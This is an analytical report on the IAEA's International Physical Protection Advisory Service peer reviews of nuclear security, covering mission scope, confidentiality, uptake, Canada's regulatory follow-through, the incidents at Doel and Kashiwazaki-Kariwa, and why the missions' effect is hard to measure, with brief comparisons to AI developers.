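The module covers only the computers that support physical protection and those that hold sensitive nuclear information, and the IAEA states that it is not a comprehensive review of a site's computer security. The systems include intrusion alarms, entry controls, material accounts, badge databases and guards' training records. At a nuclear site, they matter largely because an attacker could use them to plan a theft or switch off an alarm. The plutonium itself is kept elsewhere, behind a physical barrier, whereas an AI developer's computers hold the very thing that needs protecting.

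At the national level, the team asks whether the state's design basis threat includes cyberattack and whether the regulator sets computer security requirements for the sites it licenses. It also asks how well the regulator's inspectors are trained in computer security and who would help a site under attack.

The Guidelines list ten areas to review at the site, from security policy to recovery after an attack, and four broader topics such as risk management. Many of the sample questions would suit an AI company with little change. Several concern access: who can reach sensitive data, whether employees have only the privileges their work requires, whether the site cancels departing staff's accounts immediately, who holds the encryption keys, and which systems people use remotely and why.

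Others deal with how data and equipment move. Experts review the rules for portable drives, personal devices and laptops that staff take home, and whether the site controls what data leaves its systems. They ask how the site guards against flawed or malicious software from suppliers. They also ask who watches for covert intrusions, what training those people have, and whether backups are as well protected as the originals.

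For each area, the Guidelines give the team an aim, a list of documents to request and a set of questions. One question is whether the site looks for weaknesses through penetration tests, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission. The module does not call for the team to run such tests. One mission credited an operator with a good practice for building a replica of its digital systems, on which it could test defences aggressively without endangering the plant.

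The module's text is from 2014, and a few questions, such as those on modems, now look dated. The IAEA acknowledges in the same chapter that computer threats change rapidly and that sites need to keep reassessing them. The Guidelines encourage experts to go beyond the specimen questions, so a team can ask about newer problems, but how well it does so will depend on its members.

### The confidentiality rules

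The host decides which sensitive information to share, though the IAEA points out that a team can be more thorough if it receives more. Team members must protect everything they learn. They sign an IAEA form, the Confidentiality Undertaking for Non-Staff Members, and the host may also ask them to sign its own declaration.

The experts must handle their notes and draft sections according to the host's national rules for sensitive information. If the host has no rule for field notes, the IAEA's own procedures apply, and only people who need to know the contents may see them. At the end of the mission, the team must destroy, delete or return to the host all sensitive information it has received or produced, including electronic files. The technical officer is responsible for collecting this material and returning or destroying it before the team leaves the country.

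After that, only the host's and the IAEA's copies of the final report remain. The IAEA marks its copy highly confidential and keeps it for use in future cooperation with that host. It needs the host government's express permission to release even part of the report. The host may publish it, as Australia did after removing sensitive details.

These rules control documents well, but experts still go home with what they remember, often to jobs in their own governments' nuclear agencies. The undertaking covers that knowledge too, although a breach would be hard to detect. Hosts therefore have another reason to care about who is on the team and what they reveal to it.

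### Why a team may be unable to judge whether protection works

A site's protection succeeds if guards can stop intruders before they reach their target, which depends largely on timing. Suppose intruders set off an alarm at the fence, and the remaining barriers would delay them for eight minutes. Guards who need six minutes to arrive in sufficient strength can stop them. But the delay depends on the attackers. With explosives, they might get through the same barriers in three minutes, and the same guards would arrive too late.

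A reviewer needs the delay times, the response times and the design basis threat to make this calculation, and the IAEA accepts that a host may withhold all three from the team. Testing the figures for even one site would also take up much of the few days the team has to gather information.

The team reviews how the host reaches its own judgment. It can ask whether the operator tests its alarms and guards, how the operator chooses the test scenarios, and whether the regulator checks the results. The team doesn't need to know what the design basis threat contains to find out whether the state used a systematic process to draw it up. The IAEA's published list of good practices includes one credited to a research reactor where several agencies regularly tested the guards in mock attacks, called "force-on-force" exercises. A team can credit a site for such exercises without learning how often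 the guards lost.

Reviewers can identify important failures without seeing any secret figures. For example, they can find that an operator has never tested its guards against a mock attack.

The approach works less well when the host applies a sound method to bad data. An operator might carefully calculate that its barriers would delay an intruder for eight minutes, using a manufacturer's figure for a door that was later installed badly. The documents would be in order and the staff would answer honestly, so the team would have little chance of finding the mistake unless an expert happened to notice the bad installation.

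The IAEA calls its missions "performance oriented". In the Guidelines, this means only that teams accept different national approaches, not that they measure how well protection performs. The limit on judging effectiveness is not absolute, because a host can choose to share its figures. The host can also ask the IAEA afterwards for advice on how to do its own assessment of effectiveness.

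## Which states invite missions, and which sites stay closed?

The IAEA sends missions only by invitation, so governments decide whether to host one and what to show the team. By September 2023, 60 states had hosted a mission, fewer than half the number that had joined the amended Convention.

### Uptake since 1996

The table shows how the total has grown. The 2016 figures come from Nilsson and colleagues, the 25th anniversary figures from an IAEA article, and the 2023 figures from the IAEA's *International Physical Protection Advisory Service*, an account of the 100th mission, in Zambia.

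| Date | Missions completed | States that had hosted | Follow-up missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | The first missions | 2 (Bulgaria and Slovenia) | 0 |
| November 2014 | 63 | 40 | 15 |
| October 2016 | 74 | 46 | Not stated |
| 25th anniversary, about 2021 | 96 | 57 | 22 |
| September 2023 | 100 | 60 | 22 |
| October 2026 | 112 | At least 63 | Not stated |

Missions averaged 3.6 a year from 1996 to 2016, and in eight of those years the IAEA carried out only one or two. The pace rose to nearly six a year between November 2014 and October 2016, then fell to just under four. Only four missions took place between the anniversary and September 2023, perhaps because of the pandemic. The IAEA completed five in the year to June 2025.

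Nearly four in ten of the first 100 missions went to a state that a team had already reviewed. Of the 100, 22 were follow-up missions, a similar share to 2014, when the count was 15 out of 63. About 17 more must have been repeat full missions, which some states have invited instead of a follow-up and which the IAEA counts separately. We get that number by subtracting the 22 follow-ups, 60 first visits and one visit to the IAEA's own laboratories from the total.

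Europe hosted 60 of the first 100 missions, Asia and the Pacific 18, Africa 11, Latin America and the Caribbean nine, and North America two. The Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of nuclear policy, describes "a clear split in levels of engagement": more of the Western countries it covers have accepted missions, while some other countries have never hosted one.

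The total also includes missions that had little to do with nuclear sites. In Rwanda, a six-person team reviewed only radioactive material and visited a thermal power station that uses radioactive sources for measurement (IAEA (2024)). Kenya's first mission, in November 2025, had the same limited scope.

### Why governments ask

Some invitations began as promises between leaders. At the first Nuclear Security Summit, in 2010, President Obama pledged that the United States would host a mission, and it did so in 2013. At the 2014 summit, 35 countries backed a joint initiative that called for regular peer reviews such as IPPAS. The IAEA published the initiative as INFCIRC/869.

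Missions in the table were most frequent around the last two summits, in 2014 and 2016. This timing suggests that the pledges produced invitations, but it is the only evidence, and other changes could also have contributed. The IAEA issued its new mission Guidelines in 2014 and had recently added computer security to the service. The pledges did not make reviews very regular, as the United States waited 11 years before its second mission.

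Other governments request missions because they are building new nuclear facilities. Bangladesh hosted its second mission in late 2025, while its first nuclear power plant was under construction. According to Energy Jobline's *IAEA Completes International Physical Protection Advisory Service Mission in Kenya*, Kenya was preparing to establish its first nuclear research reactor. Changing a site's security usually costs less before it opens, so an early review is appealing. The prospect of IAEA help after a mission probably matters most to states with small regulators.

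States with long experience tend to emphasise the value of an outside view. Bernard Stauffer, a section head at the Swiss nuclear inspectorate, said before his country's 2023 follow-up mission that a visit "shows possible blind spots". He thought a host should treat the visit as a challenge to its national system and "not as a grading". Switzerland expected most of the extra advice to concern areas where it was still making improvements.

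Hosting also brings prestige. Pakistan's regulator said the experts' insights "validate our robust physical protection measures", although he also called them a baseline for further improvement (BolNews, *Pakistan's Nuclear Security*). The head of the IAEA gave the United States its 2024 mission report at a ceremony during a conference in Vienna (Department of Energy (2024)). Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 28 No. 23* quotes the American view that hosting "models good global nuclear security citizenship".

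A government has reason to show the team its weakest site if it wants advice, but if it wants prestige, it may prefer to fix its problems before inviting a mission and then show a good site. Most hosts probably want some of both, and an outsider who sees only the press release can't tell which motive led to the choice of site.

### Which nuclear-armed states have hosted

Five of the nine nuclear-armed states have hosted a mission or appear in the IAEA's listings.

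| State | Record |
|---|---|
| United States | Missions in 2013 and 2024 |
| United Kingdom | Mission in 2011, follow-up in 2016 |
| France | Had hosted by October 2016 |
| China | Had requested a mission by October 2016; the IAEA's calendar lists one |
| Pakistan | First mission in 2026 |
| Russia | Had not hosted by October 2016; no confirmed mission since |
| India | No confirmed mission |
| Israel | No confirmed mission |
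| North Korea | No confirmed mission; left the IAEA in 1994 |

Nilsson and her co-authors named France, the United Kingdom and the United States as the nuclear-weapon states that had hosted missions, and China as the fourth to request one. The entry for China rests on that request and on the IAEA calendar. The evidence on Russia is indirect, since it is the only one of the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty that they did not name as having hosted or requested a mission.

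No mission to India or Israel has been confirmed, which suggests but does not prove that neither has hosted one, since a host can ask the IAEA to keep some information confidential. India, Israel and Russia have all joined the amended Convention, so they have accepted the main standard that teams use, apparently without inviting a team to apply it at home. North Korea has not joined even the original Convention.

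The sites that nuclear-armed states open to missions vary considerably in sensitivity. The 2011 mission to Britain visited Sellafield and the port of Barrow, which handles shipments of nuclear material (Daily Energy Insider). Sellafield stores most of Britain's civil plutonium, which makes it one of the country's most important civil nuclear sites.

Pakistan has an estimated 170 warheads, according to ABC Color's *El OIEA evalúa por primera vez la seguridad nuclear de Pakistán* (2026), but the only site it opened was the shut-down power plant in Karachi. The plant's security matters because it still stores spent fuel, but that fuel is highly radioactive, and a thief would need to process it chemically to extract plutonium. The visit therefore reveals little about how Pakistan guards weapons-ready material.

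### How the United States chose a site in 2024

The second mission to the United States shows how a host sets a mission's scope. Jill Hruby described how this was done in a speech at the mission's opening, *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby Remarks at International Physical Protection Advisory Service* (2024). At the time, she led the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for American nuclear weapons.

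The US government announced in March 2022 that it would host another mission, and sent the formal request that December. In February 2023 an NNSA office chose the Sandia Pulsed Reactor Facility in Albuquerque, New Mexico, as the site. The team visited from 26 February to 8 March 2024.

The facility belongs to Sandia National Laboratories, which helps design and maintain American nuclear weapons. But the facility itself carries out experiments on nuclear chain reactions and gives hands-on safety training, according to the IAEA (2024).

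The choice of site also determined which national rules the team reviewed. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulates commercial power plants and some other civil sites, while the Department of Energy oversees security at its own laboratories. The commission hosted the 2013 mission, which reviewed the commission's rules and visited one site, a research reactor at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The 2024 mission reviewed the Department of Energy's rules and used one research site, the Sandia facility, to see how they worked in practice.

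Hruby argued that by opening a weapons laboratory to foreign experts, the United States could show other governments that a mission need not expose secrets, a worry she said member states had often raised. The mission partly supports her argument, because the team entered a site inside the American weapons complex. But the government had chosen a site where it believed a visit would create no national security risk, and had a year to prepare it. Another government could accept her argument and still refuse to open a site where it would be harder for reviewers to examine the security without seeing secrets.

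The visit took a lot of work. Sandia Lab News' *Making it happen* (2025) reports that the NNSA gave a security award for planning and running the mission, and that 70 people received certificates. The visiting team had nine members. A smaller state could probably host with far fewer staff, but this workload might make a government hesitate to offer several sites at once.

The team concluded that the United States had "a robust nuclear security regime". It had some basis for a national judgment because it had reviewed national laws and procedures as well as the Sandia facility. But the review could not show how well guards and alarms worked at the dozens of other American sites that hold nuclear material.

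### Y-12 and the military stocks

One of those sites had already suffered a serious security failure. In July 2012 three peace activists, including an 82-year-old nun, broke into the Y-12 weapons plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. They cut through the fences and reached the outside wall of a building that stores highly enriched uranium. The Department of Energy's inspector general later found that security cameras had been out of order and that guards had responded poorly to alarms.

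No IPPAS team had visited the United States before the break-in, so it is not evidence that a mission missed anything. But the choice of site can limit a mission's value. The two missions to the United States since then each went to a research site, so neither could establish whether Y-12 had corrected its failings. The inspector general could investigate the plant without waiting for an invitation.

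The Nuclear Threat Initiative estimated in 2015 that military stocks made up more than four-fifths of the world's weapons-usable nuclear material (highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium). Such estimates are rough because governments publish little about these stocks. The amended Convention excludes military material, so on this estimate less than a fifth of the total falls within the ordinary scope of a mission. Teams will have seen how an even smaller share is protected, because hosts do not open every civil site.

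These shares are by weight, which is an imperfect measure of risk. Military sites often have more guards than civil ones, and a thief might prefer a university reactor with a few kilograms of highly enriched uranium to a weapons plant with tonnes of it. Still, Y-12 shows that outsiders cannot assume military material is well protected just because it is important.

### Who serves on the teams

The British-led team that went to Bangladesh in 2025 included a Russian and an American, although their governments were on bad terms. According to NEI Magazine, the team visited the Rooppur power plant and a research reactor used for physics and biology.

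Russia is supplying Rooppur's two reactors, which are of Russian design. The Russian expert may therefore have known more than most about the plant, but also came from a country with an interest in the plant's reputation. A mixed team can help here because its members reach conclusions by consensus.

The team's public findings were less flattering than those in Pakistan or the United States. It praised the commitment and openness of the Bangladeshi authorities, but noted that parts of the regulatory framework were in the "early stages of implementation". It also called national capacity building essential to keeping a skilled workforce. Bangladesh first hosted a mission in 2009, so outsiders had reviewed it only twice in 16 years. In that time, it went from having a single research reactor to building a large power plant.

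Teams in nuclear-armed states have been less mixed. The team that visited the United States in 2024 had a Canadian leader, one IAEA staff member and experts from Argentina, Australia, the Czech Republic, Japan, Poland, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It had no Russian or Chinese members, while the team in Pakistan had both but no Americans or Indians. Hosts approve the names, so the membership probably reflects whom each government was willing to admit, although the availability of experts may also have mattered. Russians and Americans can evidently work together in a third country, but it is much less clear that either government would let the other's experts review its own sites.

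### Could every state have regular reviews?

Nilsson and colleagues estimated in 2016 how many missions a year the IAEA would need to run if peer review became routine. They took the 56 countries with research reactors as the minimum number with a nuclear programme. Reviewing each one every five years would take about 11 missions a year, which they rounded to ten. They then assumed that at least 100 countries have highly radioactive sources, and that a tenth of these would ask for a review in any year. This adds another ten missions, for a total of about 20.

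The estimate probably counts some countries twice, since those with research reactors usually have radioactive sources too. If one mission covered both, the 56 countries would need about 11 missions a year and the other 44 would need between four and five, or roughly 16 in all. Since 2022, the IAEA has also offered a separate review of how states regulate radioactive material, which could take over part of the work. The agency completed three of these reviews in the year to June 2025.

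Even the lower figure is about four times the actual rate. The IAEA completed 12 missions in the three years after its 100th. At that rate, each of the 56 countries would get a visit about once every 14 years, even if the IAEA sent teams nowhere else. Nilsson and her co-authors counted more than 700 reactors that could be candidates, so a programme that reviewed individual sites would need to be much larger still. They therefore proposed that missions concentrate on national systems, visit a few sites as examples, and leave most of the checking at facilities to national regulators.

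A shortage of experts is one obstacle. Twenty missions a year, with five to nine invited experts on each, would require filling 100 to 180 places. Just over 250 people served on the first 100 missions, which spanned 27 years. Nilsson and her co-authors judged that there were "nowhere near" enough qualified people. They also found no clear criteria for who qualified, and proposed an internationally accepted certificate, with training at national nuclear security centres.

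Money is another constraint. The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* sets the 2026 regular budget, which pays for everything from safeguards to technical assistance, at €442.1 million. That is no increase in cash terms, despite rising demand for the agency's services. Inflation will reduce what the budget buys, so a large expansion of IPPAS would probably depend on voluntary contributions from member states.

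But a shortage of experts and money may not be the main reason missions are so rare. In October 2016, soon after the last summit, the IAEA had requests from 11 countries for the next couple of years, or five or six a year, which was close to the number it was already carrying out. More staff would not have brought the total near 20 unless many more governments had asked. The estimate depends on states adopting a policy of inviting reviews at regular intervals, and most have not.

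## What have missions changed, and what have they missed?

A mission report has no legal force, so its findings have no effect until someone in the host state acts on them. The best-documented example is Canada, where the regulator took ten years to write several findings from a 2015 mission into binding rules. The regulator also had other reasons for rewriting the rules. Less is known about what other hosts did. It is also an open question what a mission could have caught before the serious security failures in Belgium and Japan.

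### How advice turns into change

Some changes happen before the team arrives. Bayer found that preparation "challenges assumptions even before the mission begins". He would like the IAEA to emphasize self-assessment more, as it already does in its reviews of nuclear safety regulators. This would mean more work for the host, but the visiting experts could make better use of their two weeks.

After the mission, the host needs an action plan. Bayer considers it vital that the plan make one organisation responsible for each finding. He also advises hosts to record the background to each finding in more detail than the mission report does, because people soon forget it. Progress can take years, especially when it depends on organisations for which nuclear security is a side issue.

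A mission can't enforce its findings, but the national regulator can turn a finding into a regulation or licence condition, then inspect sites and penalise operators that don't comply. This works best for findings about operators. If the team finds that the regulator itself has too little money or independence, the regulator usually can't fix that without a ministry or parliament.

States with few resources may depend on the IAEA's help after a mission. Some have a long-term plan with the agency, called an Integrated Nuclear Security Sustainability Plan, which can include this help. When a site gets better fences after a mission, the money may have mattered more than the advice, although the mission may have shown where to spend it.

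A follow-up mission gives the host a deadline. For its 2017 follow-up, Australia had to prepare formal responses to the recommendations and suggestions from 2013. Two of the original experts returned, and Bayer valued both their continuity and the newcomers' "fresh eyes". The aim was to close every finding, but some were still in progress, some had turned into new findings, and Australia had decided not to accept others. Bayer says this was common in other countries too. A host may have a good reason to reject advice, such as a conflict with its legal system, but outsiders seldom learn the reason.

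Missions can also change the countries that supply the experts. Twelve Canadians had served on 31 missions abroad by April 2016, according to a news release from the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), the country's nuclear regulator. Petteri Tiippana, who headed Finland's regulator in 2023, told the IAEA that experts could use what they learned on missions to make improvements at home. This benefit is real but hard to trace, because an inspector who copies an idea from abroad doesn't need to record where it came from.

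### Canada's response to its 2015 mission

The team was in Canada from 19 to 30 October 2015 and covered all five modules. It visited the Bruce nuclear power plant, a store for used fuel, a research reactor at McMaster University and a processing plant run by Nordion. CNSC (2015) lists meetings with six federal bodies and representatives of at least four police forces, which suggests how many organisations a response might have to involve.

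The team made three recommendations and 30 suggestions, and identified 21 good practices. According to World Nuclear News' *Canada chooses to share IAEA security report* (2016), one recommendation concerned a review of the resources available to the regulator, and the other two concerned computer security.

The team also praised Canada's computer security as one of the areas where the regulator most clearly encouraged practices that went beyond its rules. The praise is compatible with the recommendations because Canada's Nuclear Security Regulations did not cover cyber security at the time. Operators could easily do more than the regulations required, but the commission had no specific cyber security requirement to enforce.

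The commission's first response was quick. By 31 March 2016 it had completed a management action plan, which was awaiting approval, according to CNSC's *Canada's International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS) Mission 2015* (2016). It published the mission report the following week, with sensitive passages removed.

Changing the regulations took much longer. The commission held workshops with the nuclear industry in 2016 and 2017. CNSC's *Stakeholder Workshop Report*, on the 2016 event, includes the mission's findings among the material for a review of the regulations. Two discussion papers followed in 2021, one specifically on cyber security and digital information. The government published draft regulations in November 2022, seven years after the mission. It acknowledged in Canada Gazette's *Nuclear Security Regulations, 2023* (2022) that the rules then in force still had no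 provision on cyber security.

The final version of the regulations came into force in October 2025. Sites that already had a licence can follow the old regulations for two more years, so some of the new duties may not apply to them until October 2027, 12 years after the mission.

In the explanation included with the rules in Canada Gazette's *Nuclear Security Regulations* (2025), the government says that the rules address findings from international reviews, and it names several subjects that the 2015 team raised. The table compares these subjects, and the three recommendations, with what Canada did later.

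| Subject of the finding | What Canada did later | What else may explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator's resources | The 2022 budget gave the regulator C$50.7 million over five years | The money was for regulating small reactors and working with other countries on common rules |
| Computer security | The regulator required a cyber security standard from 2015; the 2025 rules make sites assess cyber threats and protect relevant systems | Cyberattacks were increasing, and the standard dates from 2014 |
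| A two-person rule in the alarm station | The 2025 rules require a design or working method that stops a lone operator from disabling security measures | IAEA guidance also stressed the danger from insiders |
| Security culture | Operators must develop and promote it | It is already a principle of the amended Convention |
| Sensitive information | Operators must identify it and protect it, on paper and in digital form | Cyberattacks were increasing |
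| The link between material accounting and security | Operators must manage how safety, security and safeguards affect one another | IAEA guidance |

The clearest example of a finding that became law concerns the alarm station, where staff monitor a site's alarms and cameras. A corrupt employee working there alone could switch off an alarm for an accomplice. The team suggested bringing Canada's rules closer to international guidance on having two people present. The regulator adopted the purpose of this advice but let site operators choose the method. Under the new rules, they can still have one person staff the station if they design or run it so that this person cannot tamper with security measures.

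This finding and those on security culture and material accounting must have been among the 30 suggestions, since the three recommendations were about resources and computer security. Suggestions therefore led to new legal duties in Canada, which supports Bayer's view that a suggestion can be as important as a recommendation.

### How much of the change was due to the mission?

The mission probably influenced the content of the new regulations more than the decision to write them. The old ones were out of date. Canada had last revised them substantially in 2006, and they relied on a 1994 personnel screening standard, did not address drones, and set no minimum standard for training private guards.

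Canada also wanted to build small modular reactors, which are smaller than conventional power reactors and which developers hope to make largely in factories. A government-backed study criticized the old regulations because they would require these reactors to have security comparable to that of a full-sized plant. On a page about cutting red tape, the CNSC says the change to the regulations was based on commitments in the country's small reactor plan.

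The government's estimates of costs and benefits also suggest motives beyond the mission. The 2022 draft had a net cost, and its largest expense was C$13.35 million for cyber security and protecting sensitive information. The final version had estimated benefits of C$221.5 million, nearly nine-tenths of which came from letting operators decide how many security staff they need. This flexibility may be sensible if operators have to prove that their protection works, but it is hard to attribute to a mission whose known findings mostly called for more protection.

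The effect of the IAEA's written guidance is harder to separate from that of the mission. The 2016 workshop also considered recent IAEA publications on computer security and on the essential elements of a national regime. The mission team had compared Canada with the IAEA's guidance, so its advice to the regulator was much the same as that in the publications. The team's main contribution was probably to show where Canadian rules fell short and to give the regulator an outside opinion it could cite to industry and ministers.

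Practice at the sites may also have changed faster than the legislation. Ibrahim, Jung and colleagues, who work at the commission, write that in 2015 its staff required licensees to implement N290.7, a Canadian standard for cyber security at nuclear facilities. Power plants and research sites have applied it since then. The staff imposed the requirement outside the regulations, which shows that a regulator can add new duties well before the law changes. But they did so in the same year as the mission, so the regulator may have decided on the requirement before the team arrived.

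Canada's experience is good evidence that a capable regulator takes a mission's findings seriously. It is weaker evidence that sites became more secure as a result, and little evidence of what missions change in countries where the regulator is weak or the government has no other reason to change the law.

### Finland, the United Kingdom and Switzerland

Finland has hosted three missions, in 2009, 2012 and 2022. Tiippana said that the latest produced "excellent recommendations" and that its findings were being used to revise the Nuclear Energy Act, the country's main nuclear law. Here too a mission contributed to a revision that was already under way, which may be when advice is easiest to adopt, because adding a clause to a draft law takes far less effort than reopening a settled law for a single finding.

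Tiippana also valued the chance for national experts to discuss security in confidence with the team, an opportunity he said was "not available elsewhere". Nuclear security officials can talk to few people outside their own country about their problems. If these conversations lead to better decisions, counting recommendations will not capture the benefit.

The United Kingdom was the first nuclear-weapon state to host a mission and the first to request a follow-up, according to ONR. The follow-up, in 2016, focused mainly on how Britain had acted on the recommendations and suggestions from 2011. Without the reports, the public cannot tell how many of the findings Britain had resolved, though a government that requests a follow-up presumably expects to show some progress.

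In 2023, a follow-up team reviewed Switzerland's response to a 2018 mission. It visited the power plants at Leibstadt and Beznau and a central storage site for radioactive waste. The team found "significant progress" on the earlier findings, Nuclear Engineering International reported. It also visited a hospital in Lausanne and a testing company to review the security of radioactive material, which the 2018 mission had not covered.

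"Significant progress" could mean that Switzerland had resolved nearly all the findings or only about half. The public evidence on all three countries also comes from the hosts' own regulators or the IAEA's teams, and both have an interest in the missions looking worthwhile. Their accounts may well be right, but readers have no independent account to compare them with.

Canada has published a more precise result for a different kind of review. In 2019 an IAEA team reviewed how the country regulates nuclear and radiation safety, and made four recommendations and 16 suggestions. A second team returned in June 2024 and closed 12 of the 20, according to CNSC's *2024 IRRS follow-up mission report*. Eight were still open after five years, even though the regulator was well funded and had publicly committed to improve. There appears to be no comparable public count for the 33 security recommendations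 and suggestions from 2015.

### The sabotage at Doel

On 5 August 2014 someone drained the lubricating oil from the steam turbine of Doel 4, a Belgian power reactor near Antwerp. The turbine overheated and was badly damaged, and the reactor stayed shut for more than four months. No radioactive material escaped. Investigators suspected someone with access to the plant but did not publicly identify a culprit.

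An IPPAS team reviewed Belgium's nuclear security in November 2014, three months after the sabotage, so the sabotage is not evidence that the mission missed a weakness. The sabotage did not necessarily prompt the mission either. Preparation usually takes nine months or more, so Belgium had probably asked for the review before August.

If a team had visited Doel a year earlier, it could have asked who was able to enter the turbine hall alone, whether anyone would notice unusual work there, and how the operator vetted its staff, though it could not have identified an employee who was planning to damage the plant. Teams do look at such protections against insiders. The IAEA's published good practices include one site's use of cameras to watch maintenance in sensitive areas, and another country's regular budget for a working group on insider threats.

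A team might also have paid little attention to the turbine. The amended Convention, which reviewers use as a benchmark, defines sabotage as an act that could endanger people through radiation. A plant's strictest protection covers the areas where an attack could cause a serious release, and the steam turbine is usually outside them. The damage at Doel was very expensive, but it may not have counted as sabotage under the Convention. An operator can meet that benchmark and still be vulnerable to an employee who wants to cause a large financial loss.

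The order of events also makes it hard to judge what the mission achieved. Belgium had strong reasons to tighten security after the sabotage, and more after the Brussels bombings of March 2016, so nobody outside the government could say how much of any improvement at its plants in those years was due to the mission.

### The lapses at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa

Japan hosted a mission in February 2015 and a follow-up in late 2018. Security failures later came to light at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, a large nuclear power plant. In September 2020, an employee there used a colleague's identity card to enter a reactor control room. In early 2021, it emerged that equipment for detecting intruders had been out of order in several places and that the substitute measures were inadequate.

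Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority gave the detection failures its most serious rating. In April 2021 it barred the operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), from moving nuclear fuel at the plant. The order, which prevented TEPCO from restarting the reactors, remained in place until December 2023.

This is a fairer test of the missions than Doel, but it doesn't prove that the reviewers overlooked anything. A team visits only a few of a country's sites. Even if the 2018 follow-up team had toured Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, it would have done so nearly two years before the employee entered the control room. Equipment can break down and guards can become careless in much less time.

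A team could have spotted some of the conditions that allow such lapses by asking how quickly the plant repaired broken detectors, who approved the temporary replacements, and what a guard should do when a card and a face did not match. The IAEA's list of good practices includes a site that maintains its security equipment to the same strict standards as its safety systems, and another that analyses maintenance records to predict when equipment will need replacing. An expert who knew of these examples would have had good reason to ask for the plant's repair records.

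However, the team would have relied on the plant's answers. A manager who did not know that the guards ignored mismatched cards could honestly have described a sound procedure. The team might have noticed the problem by watching the guards at work, but people tend to follow rules more closely when foreign experts are watching.

Unlike a visiting team, the national regulator could send inspectors back repeatedly, demand records, and keep the plant shut until TEPCO improved. An advisory mission cannot replace this oversight, but it may strengthen it, since the team also reviews the regulator. The 2015 and 2018 missions may have made Japan's regulator better at finding the problems at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, in which case the scandal would partly reflect the missions' success. There is no public evidence that they did, but the possibility makes a security failure after a mission ambiguous evidence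 of whether the mission worked.

### Why the effect is hard to measure

No published study appears to systematically compare nuclear security with and without IPPAS missions. Such a study would be difficult for several reasons, including secrecy.

Successful thefts and acts of sabotage are too rare to be a useful measure of whether missions work. Suppose, for illustration, that saboteurs succeed once in every 500 years of operation at an average site, and that missions halve this risk. Over ten years, 100 sites without missions would suffer two successful attacks on average, and 100 sites with missions would suffer one. But there would be about a 14% probability that the sites without missions had no attacks, and a 63% probability that those with missions had at least one. A researcher could therefore learn little from counting attacks, even though halving the risk would be a major achievement.

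Smaller lapses, such as broken alarms, are more common, but many operators report them in confidence. And if a mission persuades a country to inspect its sites more thoroughly, the number of recorded lapses could rise even as security improves.

A researcher could instead count how many findings each host resolved. This would usefully measure whether hosts follow advice, but it would give a new cover sheet for a security plan the same weight as a new system for vetting staff. A host could also score well by resolving the easy findings and leaving the important ones.

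Comparing hosts with other countries is no easier, because governments choose whether to invite a mission. When Bayer wrote his account, about 60% of the countries with nuclear power plants or research reactors had hosted one. The remaining 40% make a poor comparison group because they differ from the hosts in ways that also affect security, such as their wealth, the strength of their regulators and their willingness to let foreigners in.

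The bias may have changed direction over time. Bayer notes that the early missions went mostly to states with small or immature security systems, and that the Nuclear Security Summits later encouraged all states to use them. A comparison in 2000 might have found that hosts had worse security than other countries, simply because the countries that needed help were the ones that asked. The same comparison today could make the missions look more effective than they are, because many hosts already had strong regulators when they invited a team.

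A better method would compare countries that hosted their first mission early with similar countries that hosted one later, and check whether their regulations changed soon after each visit. Many national regulations are public, so this would not require access to secret reports. It would still have to allow for long delays, such as Canada's ten years, and for other causes, such as Canada's plans for small reactors. It would also measure only changes in the law, which may or may not have affected security at facilities.

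The IAEA holds the reports of the follow-up missions, and it has already published good practices with the hosts' names removed. If the hosts agreed, it could also publish, without naming any country, the share of findings that they had resolved, were still working on or had rejected. This would be the first broad evidence of what hosts do with the advice. It would probably make the programme look more effective than it is, though, because a government that had ignored its first report would have little reason to invite the team back.

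## What does confidentiality gain, and what does it cost?

The IAEA keeps mission reports confidential so that states will invite teams and speak openly to them. But this means that other governments and the host's own public usually can't tell whether a team found good or bad protection. A few hosts have published part of their results, and reviewers of nuclear safety and aviation publish much more. These examples give some idea of how much secrecy the missions need.

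### The case for secrecy

A regulator is more likely to admit that it has too few inspectors if the report stays within the government, because a public admission may embarrass its own minister. Confidentiality protects operators less, because the regulator usually sees the report, and they might want to hide a fault from it.

People also learn more from failure when nobody will punish them for it. The IAEA's list of good practices includes "no-fault" exercises, in which guards face a mock attack stronger than the one they are required to defeat. These exercises let operators and regulators learn in a less stressful setting. A confidential mission offers its host a similar chance to learn.

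Secrecy also keeps weaknesses from people who would exploit them. Hosts can take years to act on a finding, as Canada did with several from 2015, so a thief who read about a fault in the first year would have time to use it. This argument is strong for a broken camera at a named site but much weaker for a gap in the regulations, which anyone can already read. Nilsson and colleagues similarly say that information about a national regime is, with few exceptions, not confidential, while details of a site's protection need to be kept from a wide audience.

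Finally, a government that expected its failings to become public might not invite a team at all. By October 2016, 46 states had hosted a mission, but Nilsson and her co-authors named only three that had made results public. This gives the concern some support, though some of the others may have kept their reports secret only because that is the normal practice. Nobody has tested how many would have refused a mission if publication had been required.

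The IAEA's *2023 IPPAS-mission in The Netherlands*, a published summary of one team's findings, notes that international missions "generally do not have access to sensitive information". If so, the argument about openness is weaker, because the promise of secrecy does not persuade hosts to reveal their most dangerous secrets. It probably makes officials more willing to talk about staffing, money and disputes between agencies. Publishing those details could be embarrassing but would give a thief little help.

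### How little a press release reveals

According to Nilsson and her co-authors, the press release after a mission gives the mission's dates and the team leader's name, but usually none of the findings. They conclude that the system does not give outsiders "substantive information regarding the state of health" of a country's nuclear security. Some recent press releases have included general findings, such as those on Bangladesh's regulations, but the tone is still almost always favourable.

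A calculation with invented figures shows why a favourable press release is such weak evidence. Suppose that 100 countries protect their nuclear material well, 100 protect it poorly, and an outsider cannot tell which are which. The outsider starts with a 50% estimate that any one country is well protected.

All 200 countries host a mission. A favourable press release follows 95% of the missions to well protected countries and 90% of those to poorly protected ones. That makes 185 favourable press releases, of which 95 are about well protected countries. By Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability in the light of evidence, the outsider's new estimate is:

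P(well protected | favourable) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 0.51

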